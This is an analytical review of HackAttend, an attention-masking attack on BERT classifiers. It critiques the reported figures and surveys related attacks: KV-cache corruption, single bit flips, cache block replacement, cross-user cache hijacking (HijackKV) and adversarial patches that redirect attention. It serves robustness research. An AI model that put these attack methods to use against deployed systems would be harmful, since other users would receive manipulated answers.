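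| Task | Success rate, random order | Success rate, ranked order | Queries, random order | Queries, ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 98.9% | 98.9% | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| HellaSWAG | 99.9% | 99.9% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| ReClor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| SST-2 | 27.3% | 27.4% | 124.8 | 123.6 |

Ranking the layers and heads by importance made almost no difference. It saved between one and two queries on DREAM and SST-2, and random order was faster on HellaSWAG and ReClor. Liong and colleagues conclude that importance scores make the search more efficient, but they accept that gradients alone are enough to find vulnerable entries. Their figures support the claim about gradients much better than the claim about efficiency.

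The ranking matters somewhat more when the search is restricted. On SST-2, the restricted attack could visit only 36 matrices, a quarter of the total, and had 37% as many successes as the full attack. This is only a modest improvement on chance. If each vulnerable sentence had exactly one matrix where the mask worked, a random quarter of the matrices would include it 25% of the time, and would include a working matrix more often if some sentences had several.

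The same experiment suggests that each trial starts with a fresh mask instead of adding to the previous one. With fresh masks, a full search tries the same 144 masks in any order, so the order should not affect the success rate. If blocked entries carried over, different orders would combine different masks, and the attack would succeed on some texts under one order but not another. The success rates stayed within 0.1 percentage points of each other on every task, and the reported variance between the random runs was zero to two decimal places.

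Some of the paper's wording suggests instead that masks accumulate across heads. Liong and colleagues refer to the maximum number of layers and heads "perturbed", and they average the size of the change over all perturbed matrices, which would be unnecessary if only one matrix changed. If masks did accumulate, about 73% of the correctly classified SST-2 sentences would have kept their labels with the top 1% of entries blocked in every head of the model. If each mask replaced the last, the result means only that no single head was decisive for those sentences.

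The method of choosing entries within a head had a much clearer effect. On ReClor, Liong and colleagues compared ranking entries by gradient with ranking them by attention score. Both versions succeeded 100% of the time, but the gradient version needed an average of 7.3 queries and the attention-score version 22.8. Each query took longer with gradients (0.11 seconds against 0.08), but multiplying queries by time per query shows that the gradient version was still faster overall, at about 0.8 seconds per text against 1.8.

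The researchers suggest that because an attention score measures each entry individually, the attack may have to disturb more matrices before it breaks the path to the correct answer. But a gradient also measures entries one at a time. A more likely reason is that a high score shows only that one token attends strongly to another, not whether this helps the model reach the correct answer. Since both versions succeeded on every ReClor text, the experiment can't show whether gradients also find successful masks that attention scores miss. SST-2 would have been a better test of this, because the attack often fails there.

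### Comparison with word-substitution attacks

Liong and colleagues also compared HackAttend with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, using the first 100 successes of each attack on three of the tasks:

| Task | HackAttend | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 0.7 s, 13.1 queries | 0.9 s, 90.7 queries | 0.8 s, 64.3 queries |
| ReClor | 0.6 s, 7.3 queries | 1.9 s, 170.4 queries | 2.0 s, 103.8 queries |
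| SST-2 | 23.8 s, 67.2 queries | 0.4 s, 92.5 queries | 1.0 s, 40.0 queries |

On ReClor, HackAttend was about three times as fast as the word attacks BERT-Attack and TextFooler and used a small fraction of their queries. On DREAM, it was slightly faster than both. On SST-2, it took about 24 times as long as BERT-Attack and 60 times as long as TextFooler.

However, the query counts are not comparable, because those for TextFooler and BERT-Attack include the runs used to identify which words matter, while HackAttend ranks its entries with a single backward pass.

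HackAttend's counts also appear to leave out the runs that rank the layers and heads. Ranking the layers alone takes 12 runs, so an average of 7.3 can't include them. The SST-2 figures suggest that the counts include only trial masks. A full search that fails tries 144 masks, and 72.6% of searches failed. If each of those counted as 144, the successful searches must have averaged about 70 to give the overall average of 123.6. That is close to the 67.2 in the speed comparison.

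A fuller count can be estimated from the algorithm. Before its first trial mask, the attack needs one run for the gradients, 12 to rank the layers and 12 to rank the heads in the first layer. Adding these 25 runs to the 7.3 trials on ReClor gives at least 32, and a similar estimate for DREAM gives at least 39. Both totals are still well below the counts for both word attacks. On SST-2, 67.2 trials would take the search through five or six layers on average, with another 12 runs to rank the heads in each, for a total of about 150, which is more than either word attack needed. Visiting the layers and heads in random order would avoid all the ranking runs and reduce the ReClor total to about 6.5, plus the backward pass.

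Even so, the number of runs does not explain the 23.8 seconds on SST-2. HackAttend needed about nine times as many trial masks there as on ReClor but took 40 times as long, even though the texts are much shorter. Liong and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. The time per success may include the failed searches between successes. At a success rate of 27.4%, the attack fails on two or three sentences for every one it flips, and each failure takes 144 trials. That would bring the total to about 450 trials per success, or roughly 0.05 seconds per trial, which is plausible for short sentences.

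Word attacks also use queries to find replacements that preserve the meaning, a constraint HackAttend does not have. HackAttend's speed on the longer tasks helps researchers who want to examine many texts, but it doesn't make the attack a substitute for TextFooler.

### Why the last layer appears most often

Liong and colleagues recorded which layer contained the mask in each successful attack. On DREAM, HellaSWAG and ReClor, it was most often layer 12, the last. On SST-2, the successes were spread fairly evenly across the layers. The researchers attribute this pattern to the upper layers' role in handling long-range dependencies and global context, which sentiment analysis needs less.

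The structure of BERT suggests another reason. In layer 12, only the classification token's row can affect the answer, so all other rows have gradients of exactly zero. For a 128-token text, a masking rate of 1% lets the attack block about 164 entries per matrix. That is more than the 128 in the row, so the attack can block every entry there that has a negative gradient. In an earlier layer, the same number of blocked entries has to cover up to 128 rows that could all affect the answer. Layer 12 also has no later attention layer to compensate for a change.

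But the counts also depend on the order of the search. HackAttend stops at its first success, so the counts leave out other layers where a mask would also have worked. The attack makes up to 12 trials in a layer near the top of the ranking before it moves on. It averaged 7.3 trials on ReClor and 8.8 on HellaSWAG, so most successes probably came in the first layer it visited. The counts may therefore largely show which layer ranked first. Ties could distort them further, because every layer whose removal makes the answer wrong gets the same top score, and the researchers do not specify how the program orders such layers. If it always put the last tied layer first, layer 12 would lead the counts even if the others were just as vulnerable.

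If masks in layer 12 worked much more often than masks elsewhere, a search that started there should be shorter than one in random order. On HellaSWAG and ReClor it was slightly longer, and on DREAM it was only 7% shorter. This suggests that the search order produced much of the pattern, though it doesn't exclude a real difference between layers. Counting the successes by layer in the random-order runs would separate the two explanations, as would trying all 144 heads on every text, but Liong and colleagues report neither.

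Other studies of BERT's layers give mixed support for the idea that the last layer has a special role. Wu and colleagues found that their trained component masked the most entries in the lowest layers and progressively fewer towards the top, which they interpreted as a sign that the lower layers are more vulnerable. They argue that repeated attention makes the token vectors increasingly similar, so which token attends to which matters less in the upper layers. However, their component masked all layers together during training, while HackAttend tests a finished model one head at a time.

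Fine-tuning might explain the opposite pattern. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks. On six of them, the weights changed most in the last two layers, and the researchers concluded that these layers hold task-specific features. An attack on what a model has learned for a task might therefore work best in those layers. But SST-2 was one of the six tasks, and HackAttend found no preference for the last layer there.

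Removing whole heads does not single out the last layer either. Michel and colleagues reduced one layer of BERT-base at a time to its single best head and tested the model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points for layer 12 and by 0.96 points for layer 9, the largest drop. None of the changes was statistically significant. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) removed each of BERT-base's 144 heads in turn from two classifiers of toxic text. For a classifier of human-written comments, the most important head was L9H5, and removing it lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. For a classifier of machine-generated statements, it was L11H2, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. L11 would be the last layer if the numbering starts at zero, as it often does in code. However, these results are averages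 over thousands of texts, and a head that makes little difference on average can still decide the answer for a particular text.

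## How large a perturbation the attack needs

At a masking rate of 1%, HackAttend blocks two of the 225 entries in a head's attention matrix for a 15-token text, or three if the program rounds up. BERT-base computes 32,400 entries across all its heads for that text, so two are 0.006% of the total. However, the attack can try up to 144 such masks, one per head.

Liong and colleagues do not report how much their masks change a head's output or the scores of the possible answers. The evidence about the perturbation's size consists of counts, some of which are hard to reconcile with each other.

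### Lower masking rates

The researchers repeated the attack at a tenth and a hundredth of the original masking rate:

| Task | Success at 1% | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.01% | Entries blocked at 0.01% | Masks tried at 1% | Masks tried at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 98.9% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 5.7 | 18.6 | 58.9 |
| HellaSWAG | 99.9% | 98.9% | 92.5% | 11.5 | 8.8 | 29.7 |
| ReClor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.9% | 19.4 | 7.3 | 40.7 |
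| SST-2 | 27.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0 | 123.6 | 139.1 |

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the attack still succeeded most of the time with a hundredth as many blocked entries, but the search took three to six times as many attempts.

On SST-2 the success rate stops falling because the attack can't block less than one entry. An average sentence has about 635 entries per matrix, so a masking rate of 0.1% works out to 0.6 of an entry and 0.01% to 0.06. The program blocks one entry at either rate, except in some of the longest sentences at 0.1%, which bring the average count at that rate to 1.1. The two settings are therefore practically the same attack, with an actual masking rate of 0.16% for an average sentence and 1.6% for an eight-token sentence.

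This floor makes SST-2 the clearest result in the table. For 6.4% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly, the attack found a single entry, out of roughly 90,000 on average, whose removal changed the label. The headline success rate of 98% comes from tasks where the number of blocked entries is in doubt.

### The reported counts are too high

Liong and colleagues measure the size of a mask by its Hamming distance, the number of cells in which the original and the altered mask differ, averaged over the matrices that the attack changed. At a masking rate of 1%, this should be about 1% of the entries in a matrix. For the multiple-choice tasks it is 11 to 16 times as much:

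| Task | Mean length in tokens | Entries per matrix | 1% of entries | Reported distance | Highest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 75.3 | 5,670 | 57 | 611.4 | 492 |
| HellaSWAG | 86.7 | 7,517 | 75 | 1,222.2 | 655 |
| ReClor | 125.1 | 15,650 | 157 | 2,151.3 | 655 |
| SST-2 | 25.2 | 635 | 6 | 9.3 | 30 |

Averaging could account for the small gap on SST-2. Two sentences of 10 and 40 tokens have an average length of 25, which would give 625 entries, but their matrices have 100 and 1,600 entries, or 850 on average. Long sentences raise the mean count across the dataset in the same way. The effect is negligible on ReClor because the mean length is close to the limit of 128 tokens.

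The multiple-choice tasks also have several matrices per head, since BERT processes the passage once with each answer option. If the distance adds up the blocked entries for all three or four options, it should be three or four times as high. But the reported distances for all three multiple-choice tasks are still higher than the values in the last column of the table, which assumes that every option has the maximum length of 128 tokens (55 for SST-2).

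Accumulating masks from one head to the next does not explain the gap either. The published formula divides by the number of changed matrices, which would cancel out any accumulation. If the program left out that division, longer searches would produce larger distances, but they don't. On ReClor, the distance was 2,151.3 whether the search took an average of 5.5, 7.3 or 22.8 attempts. On SST-2, successful searches took dozens of attempts and the distance was only 9.3. Liong and colleagues also note that although the attack is allowed to visit all layers and heads, it does not necessarily perturb them all at once.

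The reported values might be closer to what the program would produce if it mistakenly added up the tokens of all the options before squaring. Four ReClor options of 125.1 tokens each make about 500 tokens, and 1% of 500 squared is about 2,500 entries. The same calculation gives 1,203 for HellaSWAG and 510 for DREAM. All three results are within 17% of the reported values, and the SST-2 figure would not change because that dataset has no options. However, the ReClor result would match the reported value only if the attacked questions averaged about 116 tokens per option. Counting the blocked cells in one run of the published program would show whether it makes this mistake.

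Until someone does this, "1%" is an unreliable description of the multiple-choice attacks. If the distances are correct, the attack blocked between 3.4% and 4.1% of the entries in a head if the blocked entries are spread over all the options, or between 11% and 16% if they are all in one option's matrix. The results at the lowest rate are less affected. Even the reported 19.4 entries on ReClor come to about five per option, or 0.03% of the entries in the head, and the attack still succeeded on 84.9% of questions.

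### Random masks and repeated attempts

Liong and colleagues also ran the attack at 1% with layers, heads and entries picked at random, to test how much the choice of entries matters. The random masks succeeded surprisingly often on the multiple-choice tasks (61.7% on DREAM, 88.4% on HellaSWAG and 77.9% on ReClor), but on only 0.6% of SST-2 sentences.

A single random mask rarely does anything, but the attacker gets up to 144 of them per text. Dividing the success rate by the average number of attempts removes most of this advantage. The table compares random entries with entries chosen by gradient, with layers and heads in random order in both cases:

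| Task | Success, random entries | Success, gradient | Successes per 100 masks, random | Successes per 100 masks, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 61.7% | 98.9% | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| HellaSWAG | 88.4% | 99.9% | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| ReClor | 77.9% | 100.0% | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| SST-2 | 0.6% | 27.3% | 0.004 | 0.22 |

Choosing entries by gradient instead of at random made each attempt five to six times as effective on DREAM and HellaSWAG, 14 times on ReClor and about 50 times on SST-2. Most of this difference is not visible in the overall success rates, because with 144 attempts even a poor method gets close to the maximum. On HellaSWAG, the success rate with gradients is only 11.5 percentage points higher than with random selection.

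The high success rates on the multiple-choice tasks are weak evidence that the attack finds special weaknesses in attention, because an attacker who knew nothing about the model's gradients would have overturned most of the same answers. The SST-2 result is more convincing. Changing one well-chosen entry flipped the model's prediction for 6.4% of sentences on that task, ten times as many as changing an average of about ten random entries did.

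A success rate after 144 attempts measures how often any damaging mask exists in the places searched, which is different from the chance that a particular small disturbance will cause an error. For the random masks, that chance was around 1 or 2% per attempt on the multiple-choice tasks and practically zero on SST-2. Allowing many attempts is not unfair in itself, and the word-substitution attacks also query a model dozens or hundreds of times.

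### Counting entries does not measure their effect

Models can lose far more attention entries than HackAttend removes without much harm, if those entries have small weights. Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, set the smallest attention weights to zero in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar encoder, without retraining either. Removing about 80% of the weights lowered performance by 0.1% to 1.3%, depending on the task. In a 25-token sentence, 80% is about 72,000 entries across 144 matrices.

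Ji and colleagues also found that in most heads, fewer than ten tokens on average account for half of a row's weight. An attacker can therefore remove much of what a head contributes to one token by blocking a few cells, so a limit on the number of cells does little to limit the damage. A limit on the total weight removed would constrain it more tightly, although the formula for a masked row shows that the effect also depends on how far the blocked values are from the rest.

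The position of the entries also matters. Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022) found in *Breaking BERT* that removing at least 78% of attention connections could have little effect if limited to later layers, but significantly reduced performance when done throughout the network. In *SparseBERT* (2021), masks based on the model's attention distribution consistently did less harm than random masks of the same sparsity on every task in the GLUE collection of language tests.

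These studies report average accuracy over a dataset, so they do not contradict HackAttend, which searches for the worst mask for each text. They do complicate Liong and colleagues' explanation for SST-2, that sentiment analysis relies less on attention. Ji and colleagues found the opposite ranking for RoBERTa, where removing attention weights reduced accuracy more on SST-2 than on question answering. Their method zeroes the smallest weights after the softmax, so the two experiments measure different kinds of reliance, but a general claim that sentiment classifiers need attention less does not fit both.

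### Thin margins

Small margins more plausibly explain the difference between tasks. If BERT-base scored the correct answer only slightly above the others on many of the multiple-choice questions, almost any disturbance anywhere in the model would change those answers.

HellaSWAG should have thin margins by design. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, generated wrong endings with a language model, then repeatedly replaced those that a classifier could easily recognize. The classifier was BERT-Large, the bigger version of the model that Liong and colleagues attacked, so the remaining endings were ones that BERT tended to confuse with real ones. People answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, while BERT-base scored 39.5% on the validation set, nearly the 39.6% that Liong and colleagues started from.

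On ReClor, BERT-base's clean accuracy was 51.8%. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, tested how much such a score depends on reading the argument. They trained BERT-base on the answer options without the passage or question, and it got 47.2% on the validation set, compared with 54.6% with the full text. On the test questions that models could not reliably answer from the options, its accuracy was 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

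BERT-base could get most of its ReClor score without the distant parts of a text, which weakens the idea that the attack works so well on ReClor because the task requires attention between those parts. Liong and colleagues' limit of 128 tokens also removed some of the distant parts, but this probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Their model scored 2.8 points below Yu and colleagues', a difference of 14 questions out of 500.

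If the rough estimate of lucky guesses on HellaSWAG is extended to the other tasks, such guesses would make up about 51% of BERT-base's correct answers on HellaSWAG, 31% on ReClor, 27% on DREAM and 6% on SST-2. The success rates of random masks follow the same order, at 88.4%, 77.9%, 61.7% and 0.6%. With only four tasks, which also differ in length and number of options, the match could be a coincidence. Lucky guesses also cannot fully explain the success rates, since random masks overturned far more HellaSWAG answers than the half attributed to luck.

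The number of attempts also suggests that some questions are more vulnerable than others. If all of DREAM's correctly answered questions were equally vulnerable, a random mask would need a 0.66% chance of success to reach 61.7% within 144 attempts, and an average search would take about 93 attempts. The actual average was 76.4. On HellaSWAG it was 39.9 instead of about 60, and on ReClor 61.2 instead of about 75. So some answers changed after a few attempts while others stayed correct under every mask tried, which is consistent with widely varying margins. Differences in how much each question depends on particular heads could produce the same pattern.

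### Separating thin margins from fragile attention

The missing experiment would record each text's margin before the attack and compare masks with other disturbances of the same size. For every successful mask, a researcher could measure how much it changes the token vectors after the masked layer, then make an equally large change through that layer's feed-forward network. Both changes should follow the gradient, so that they are equally well targeted. If the two flip answers equally often at a given margin, the attack has mainly found answers the model was already unsure of, but if masks flip them more often, attention is a weak point.

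It would also help to find the smallest mask that flips the model's prediction on each text, instead of fixing the masking rate in advance. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) sorts texts into attackable and robust ones by the smallest change to their words that flips the prediction. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), different attack methods ranked samples almost identically by the perturbation they required. If the same texts were also easy to attack with both HackAttend and TextFooler, and this overlap disappeared among texts with similar margins, that would count against a special role for attention.

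In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined Laya, a newer encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the correct option's name onto a wrong description, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with that name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked attention to each option's name from its marker token, where the model scores that option, in every head of layers 14 to 17 (of 28). This reduced the rate to 16.2%, while accuracy on the unaltered questions fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

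Khan and colleagues included the controls that the HackAttend experiments lack. Blocking the marker's attention to the question, to the text or to the other options changed the rate by less than six points in any four-layer window. In the model's raw scores, the option with the misleading name led the correctly described one by a median of 12.2 points before the mask and trailed it by 22.4 afterwards. Nearly tied answers can't account for a shift of that size, so the blocked connections clearly mattered here.

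But no single head had much influence. Replacing one head's output with its average changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, and a head's attention to the names did not predict its effect (rank correlation 0.01). In a model with such wide gaps between scores, the researchers had to intervene in 64 heads. HackAttend probably masks only one head at a time, so narrow gaps would help explain its near-perfect success on three tasks. The comparison is loose because Khan and colleagues chose entries by the role of the tokens and did not search for the worst mask for each question.

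### One percent of entries and one percent of words

Liong and colleagues at one point describe the masking rate as a percentage of the "non-padding tokens", but their own example applies it to entries in the attention score matrix. These two measures are very different. In a 25-token sentence, a 1% mask directly removes about six of the 625 entries in one head. Replacing one token changes 4% of the text. In the first layer, this can alter every score in that token's row and column, which is 49 of the 625 entries in each of the 12 heads. In later layers, it can alter every score.

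However, a near-synonym may shift each of those thousands of scores only slightly, while a mask removes its few entries completely. Counting altered entries would therefore exaggerate the size of the word substitution, and the mask would have a size of zero if we counted altered words instead.

As the text gets longer, 1% of the entries also grows faster than 1% of the tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, 1% of the tokens is one token, but 1% of the entries in a head's attention matrix is 100, the number in a whole row. That is enough to cut one token off from all but one of the others in that head.

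Word-attack benchmarks limit the share of changed words to preserve a text's meaning, but a mask never alters that meaning. A fairer comparison would run both attacks on the same texts and measure how far each moves the classification token's final vector and how much it reduces the original margin.

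## How attention could be disturbed in a running model

HackAttend requires access to a model's parameters and the ability to apply a mask to its attention heads while it processes a text. Someone using a language model through a website has neither.

### The access objection

Masking attention scores is a poor way to sabotage a classifier, because anyone with enough access to do it could change the model's output directly. BERT's sentiment classifier outputs two numbers, one per label, and raising the lower one far enough always flips the label. HackAttend's masking flipped the label for only 27.4% of the correctly classified SST-2 sentences.

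Liong and colleagues offer HackAttend as a diagnostic, which answers this objection. Researchers examining their own model have all the access they need, and overwriting its output would teach them nothing about attention. But because HackAttend is a diagnostic, its 98% success rate does not measure the risk to a deployed system.

Another reply is that access can be partial. A software bug or hardware fault can alter some of a model's working memory without giving anyone control over its output. Attention scores and masks are unlikely to be altered this way, because the software discards them after use. Keys and values can stay in memory much longer, in the KV cache of a text-generating model. BERT has no such cache because it processes the whole text in one pass. The evidence on partial access therefore comes from other models and other kinds of alteration.

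### What happens when a stored key changes

The mask over later tokens ensures that a token's key and value never depend on what follows, so the cached copies stay valid. At each step the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, and compares the query with all the stored keys.

Suppose someone adds a vector $\delta$ to a stored key $k$. The score for a later query $q$ becomes

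$$s' = \frac{q \cdot (k + \delta)}{\sqrt{d}} = s + \frac{q \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the score changes by $\Delta$, a token with attention weight $a$ gets the new weight

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\Delta}}$$

A mask is the extreme case in which $\Delta$ is minus infinity.

In the earlier example "a dull film", the attention weight from "film" to "dull" was 0.67. Setting the key of "dull" to zero lowers its score from 2 to 0 and its weight to 0.21. Zeroing a key therefore does not remove the token from attention, and it would have raised the weight if the original score had been −2.

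An altered key also affects more of the computation than a blocked attention entry does. Every later token's query is scored against that key, and the same $\delta$ can raise the score for one query and lower it for another. The next layer then computes keys and values from the disturbed outputs and stores them too.

### Noise, zeroing and rotation

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied altered keys in GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B. They added random noise to stored keys, set some keys to zero, or rotated them, which preserves a key's length but changes its direction relative to the queries. Their most striking results come from SST-2 and SQuAD, a test in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

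| Task | Measure | Original keys | Keys with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| SQuAD | F1 | 77.4 | 7.2 |

The drop of over 23% that the researchers report on SST-2 is relative to the original accuracy. The absolute drop is 21.5 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 50% on SST-2, so the noise removed roughly half of the model's advantage over chance.

The noise had a standard deviation of 5.0, far above the values of 0.01 to 0.2 listed in the paper's description of the experiments. If the components of a query have mean 0 and variance 1, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts each score by about $\sigma$. A shift of 0.2 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 1.2, and a shift of 5 multiplies it by about 150. Trained models don't follow this assumption exactly, but noise of that size probably hides most of the pattern in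 the original scores. The result therefore shows what happens when attention in a layer becomes nearly random, and is only weak evidence about the effect of small disturbances.

It is also unclear which model produced these figures. Hossain and colleagues report altering layer 3, although they typically used layer 6 for GPT-2 and layer 12 for the two larger models. They did use layer 3 in separate tests on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT is an encoder without a KV cache, so they imitated cache corruption by altering its keys during its single pass. In one comparison across layers and strengths, DistilBERT's accuracy dropped by 0.225 to 0.400, while GPT-2 Medium's stayed the same in eight of nine settings and changed by 0.055 in the other. If the headline figures also come from DistilBERT, they are not evidence about text-generating models.

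The effects on next-token predictions also varied. The researchers measured them with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Rotation produced a divergence of 0.57 in GPT-2 Medium, and zeroing produced 0.20 in LLaMA-2 without reducing the accuracy of its top prediction. Changing only the random seed gave values below 0.05. Noise in GPT-2 Small gave 0.01, which is within that range, although the paper describes the effects in all settings as much larger than random variation.

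Hossain and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. If the change to a key has length at most $\varepsilon$, the score changes by at most $\varepsilon\|q\|/\sqrt{d}$, which follows directly from the formula for $s'$. Their theorem applies essentially the same limit to the model's next-token scores, but this doesn't follow, because those scores also depend on the stored values and on every later layer.

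### The test of three defences

The same study tested three ways to protect the cache. Cache reset periodically clears the entries in one layer. Dropout mask randomization hides random subsets of keys and values. Attention smoothing averages over time to dampen sudden changes. The training method behind S-Attend has the same name but is a different technique that masks attention entries while the model is learning.

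The test used MRPC, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning. Under attack, GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-2 both scored 60.0%, with no defence and with each of the three defences. Gemma-7B scored 0.0% throughout, even without an attack, because its tokenizer did not fit the task's labels.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the defences offer "limited but meaningful protection" against mild corruption. Their results don't support this. The undefended models lost no accuracy, so the defences had no loss to prevent. The comparison also mixes attacks, using zeroing on the undefended models, noise on those with dropout, and rotation on those with smoothing. An identical score for two very different models suggests a small test set, or models that gave nearly the same answer to every question.

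Noise did not change the success rates of Phi-3 Mini in two AI agent setups, which the researchers interpret as a sign of partial robustness. But in one setup the agent never succeeded even without noise, so its success rate couldn't fall. A more informative test used questions with retrieved documents. Corrupting the cached representation of the documents lowered a measure of how well the evidence supported the answers from 0.32 to 0.29. Corruption before retrieval or during generation had smaller effects.

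### A single bit in a stored value

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) changed much less of the cache and had a much larger effect. They flipped one bit of one number in a stored value vector, which left the attention weights in the same head unchanged. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, and flipping a bit in the exponent can multiply a number by tens of thousands. If 0.5 becomes 32,768, even a token with an attention weight of 0.01 contributes about 328 to the output, far more than all the other tokens combined.

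The tests covered LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and a 7B DeepSeek model, each fine-tuned on three multiple-choice tests and a task of sorting questions by type. For every model, task and possible answer, a single flip made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on at least 97% of test inputs, and usually on all of them. This success rate includes inputs for which the chosen answer was already correct, so it is not directly comparable with HackAttend's.

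The attacker does not need the fine-tuned model's parameters. Al Nahian and colleagues found effective positions in the public version of each model, and the same positions worked after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model similar to its starting point, so the attacker in effect had a close copy of the target, although they describe the attack as requiring only knowledge of the architecture. The experiments do not show that the positions would work in a model with the same architecture trained from scratch.

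Random faults do far less damage. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected random memory faults into the caches of three models. Accuracy on a science test fell by 0.23 to 0.78 points, and faults in keys and values were about equally harmful. As with HackAttend's masks on SST-2, the location of a change matters more than the change itself.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, asked how often a changed answer is actually wrong. They simulated flips at random positions in the cached values of Qwen3-8B, using bits that reverse a number's sign or change its size by at most half. Many services process a common set of instructions once and share the cached result among all requests, so one flip there can affect many users. The table covers answers that were correct before the flip, for the bit that changes a number's size:

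| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable answers. Yamamoto and Matsuura put it at 47% after reading the answers themselves.

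Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault, when the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. These questions were 11% of the trivia cases and accounted for all the harm there. On MMLU-Pro, they were half of the cases and accounted for 95% of the harm. Even without a fault, changing which requests the software processed together made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong. These results fit the suspicion that HackAttend's high success rates on multiple-choice tasks partly reflect answers the model was unsure of. CacheTrap's flips, however, can be large enough to override confident answers too.

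### Replacing whole blocks of the cache

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan, 2025) introduced History Swapping, an attack in which the attacker replaces a stretch of a model's cached keys and values with those from a text on another subject. The researchers asked four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they overwrote between 25% and 75% of the cache with entries from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

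The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, or about 20%. In all 64, the researchers had overwritten every layer. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The settings they list imply that they overwrote every layer in a third of the configurations, so the topic changed in about 59% of those.

The outcome also depended on how much of the cache they replaced, but not in a simple way. In one series with the 8B model, replacing 25% changed the topic after a delay, replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and replacing 75% changed the topic immediately. Even then, the answer ended with a neat table about coffee. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the plan for the table formed early and was preserved in the untouched part of the cache.

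The experiment used only this pair of topics. It also replaced keys and values together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from altered attention weights and how much from altered content.

### How plausible are altered caches?

Caches already get corrupted without an attacker. Programs that serve language models divide the cache into blocks and keep a table of which request uses which block. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 past bugs in the cache management of two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found 8 new ones. In one case, two requests shared the stored beginning "It is", and a bug made one of them write its next word, "job", over "is". The other request then used the wrong keys and values. Nothing crashed, because the program was writing to memory it was allowed to use.

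Outsiders could also exploit some bugs in serving software. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a bug that let one request corrupt the cache used by another request running at the same time. The affected model could then give a wrong answer to a math problem in fluent, confident prose.

An ordinary user may be able to disturb attention without exploiting a bug. Some services reuse a passage's cached keys and values wherever the passage appears, although these depend on the text that originally came before it. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a user could choose that earlier text to influence the answers given to other people who later submitted the same harmless passage. The average success rate was 94%. The attack works only where a service shares cached keys and values between users regardless of the passage's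 position.

Deliberate hardware faults are harder to assess. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the risk to vLLM's maintainers, who declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to direct a physical fault into a long-lived shared block, and that error-correcting memory detects most flipped bits. They recommend storing a checksum for each block and verifying it before use, a method that caught all 120 simulated flips in their earlier tests.

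These cases partly answer the access objection, because people and accidents can alter a model's internal state without controlling its output. However, none of the cases involves blocking a few chosen attention scores in one head.

### Inputs that redirect attention

An attacker can also disturb attention through the input alone. The most direct evidence comes from research on vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

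Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, designed a small image patch to draw attention away from everything else. Their method, Attention-Fool, adjusts the pixels to raise the average score between all $n$ queries and the key of the attacker's patch, $k_*$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The attack raises one token's attention score for every query, so the softmax reduces the weight on the other tokens. This is the opposite of a mask's effect. The full objective combines these scores across heads and layers, favoring the heads that are easiest to redirect, and usually adds the ordinary loss for a wrong answer.

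The researchers work with scores because the softmax often leaves very small gradients for the attention weights. In the models they examined, the part of the gradient passing through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part passing through the values. An ordinary gradient attack therefore treats attention as nearly fixed. HackAttend reports the same difficulty in heads where the gradients vanished.

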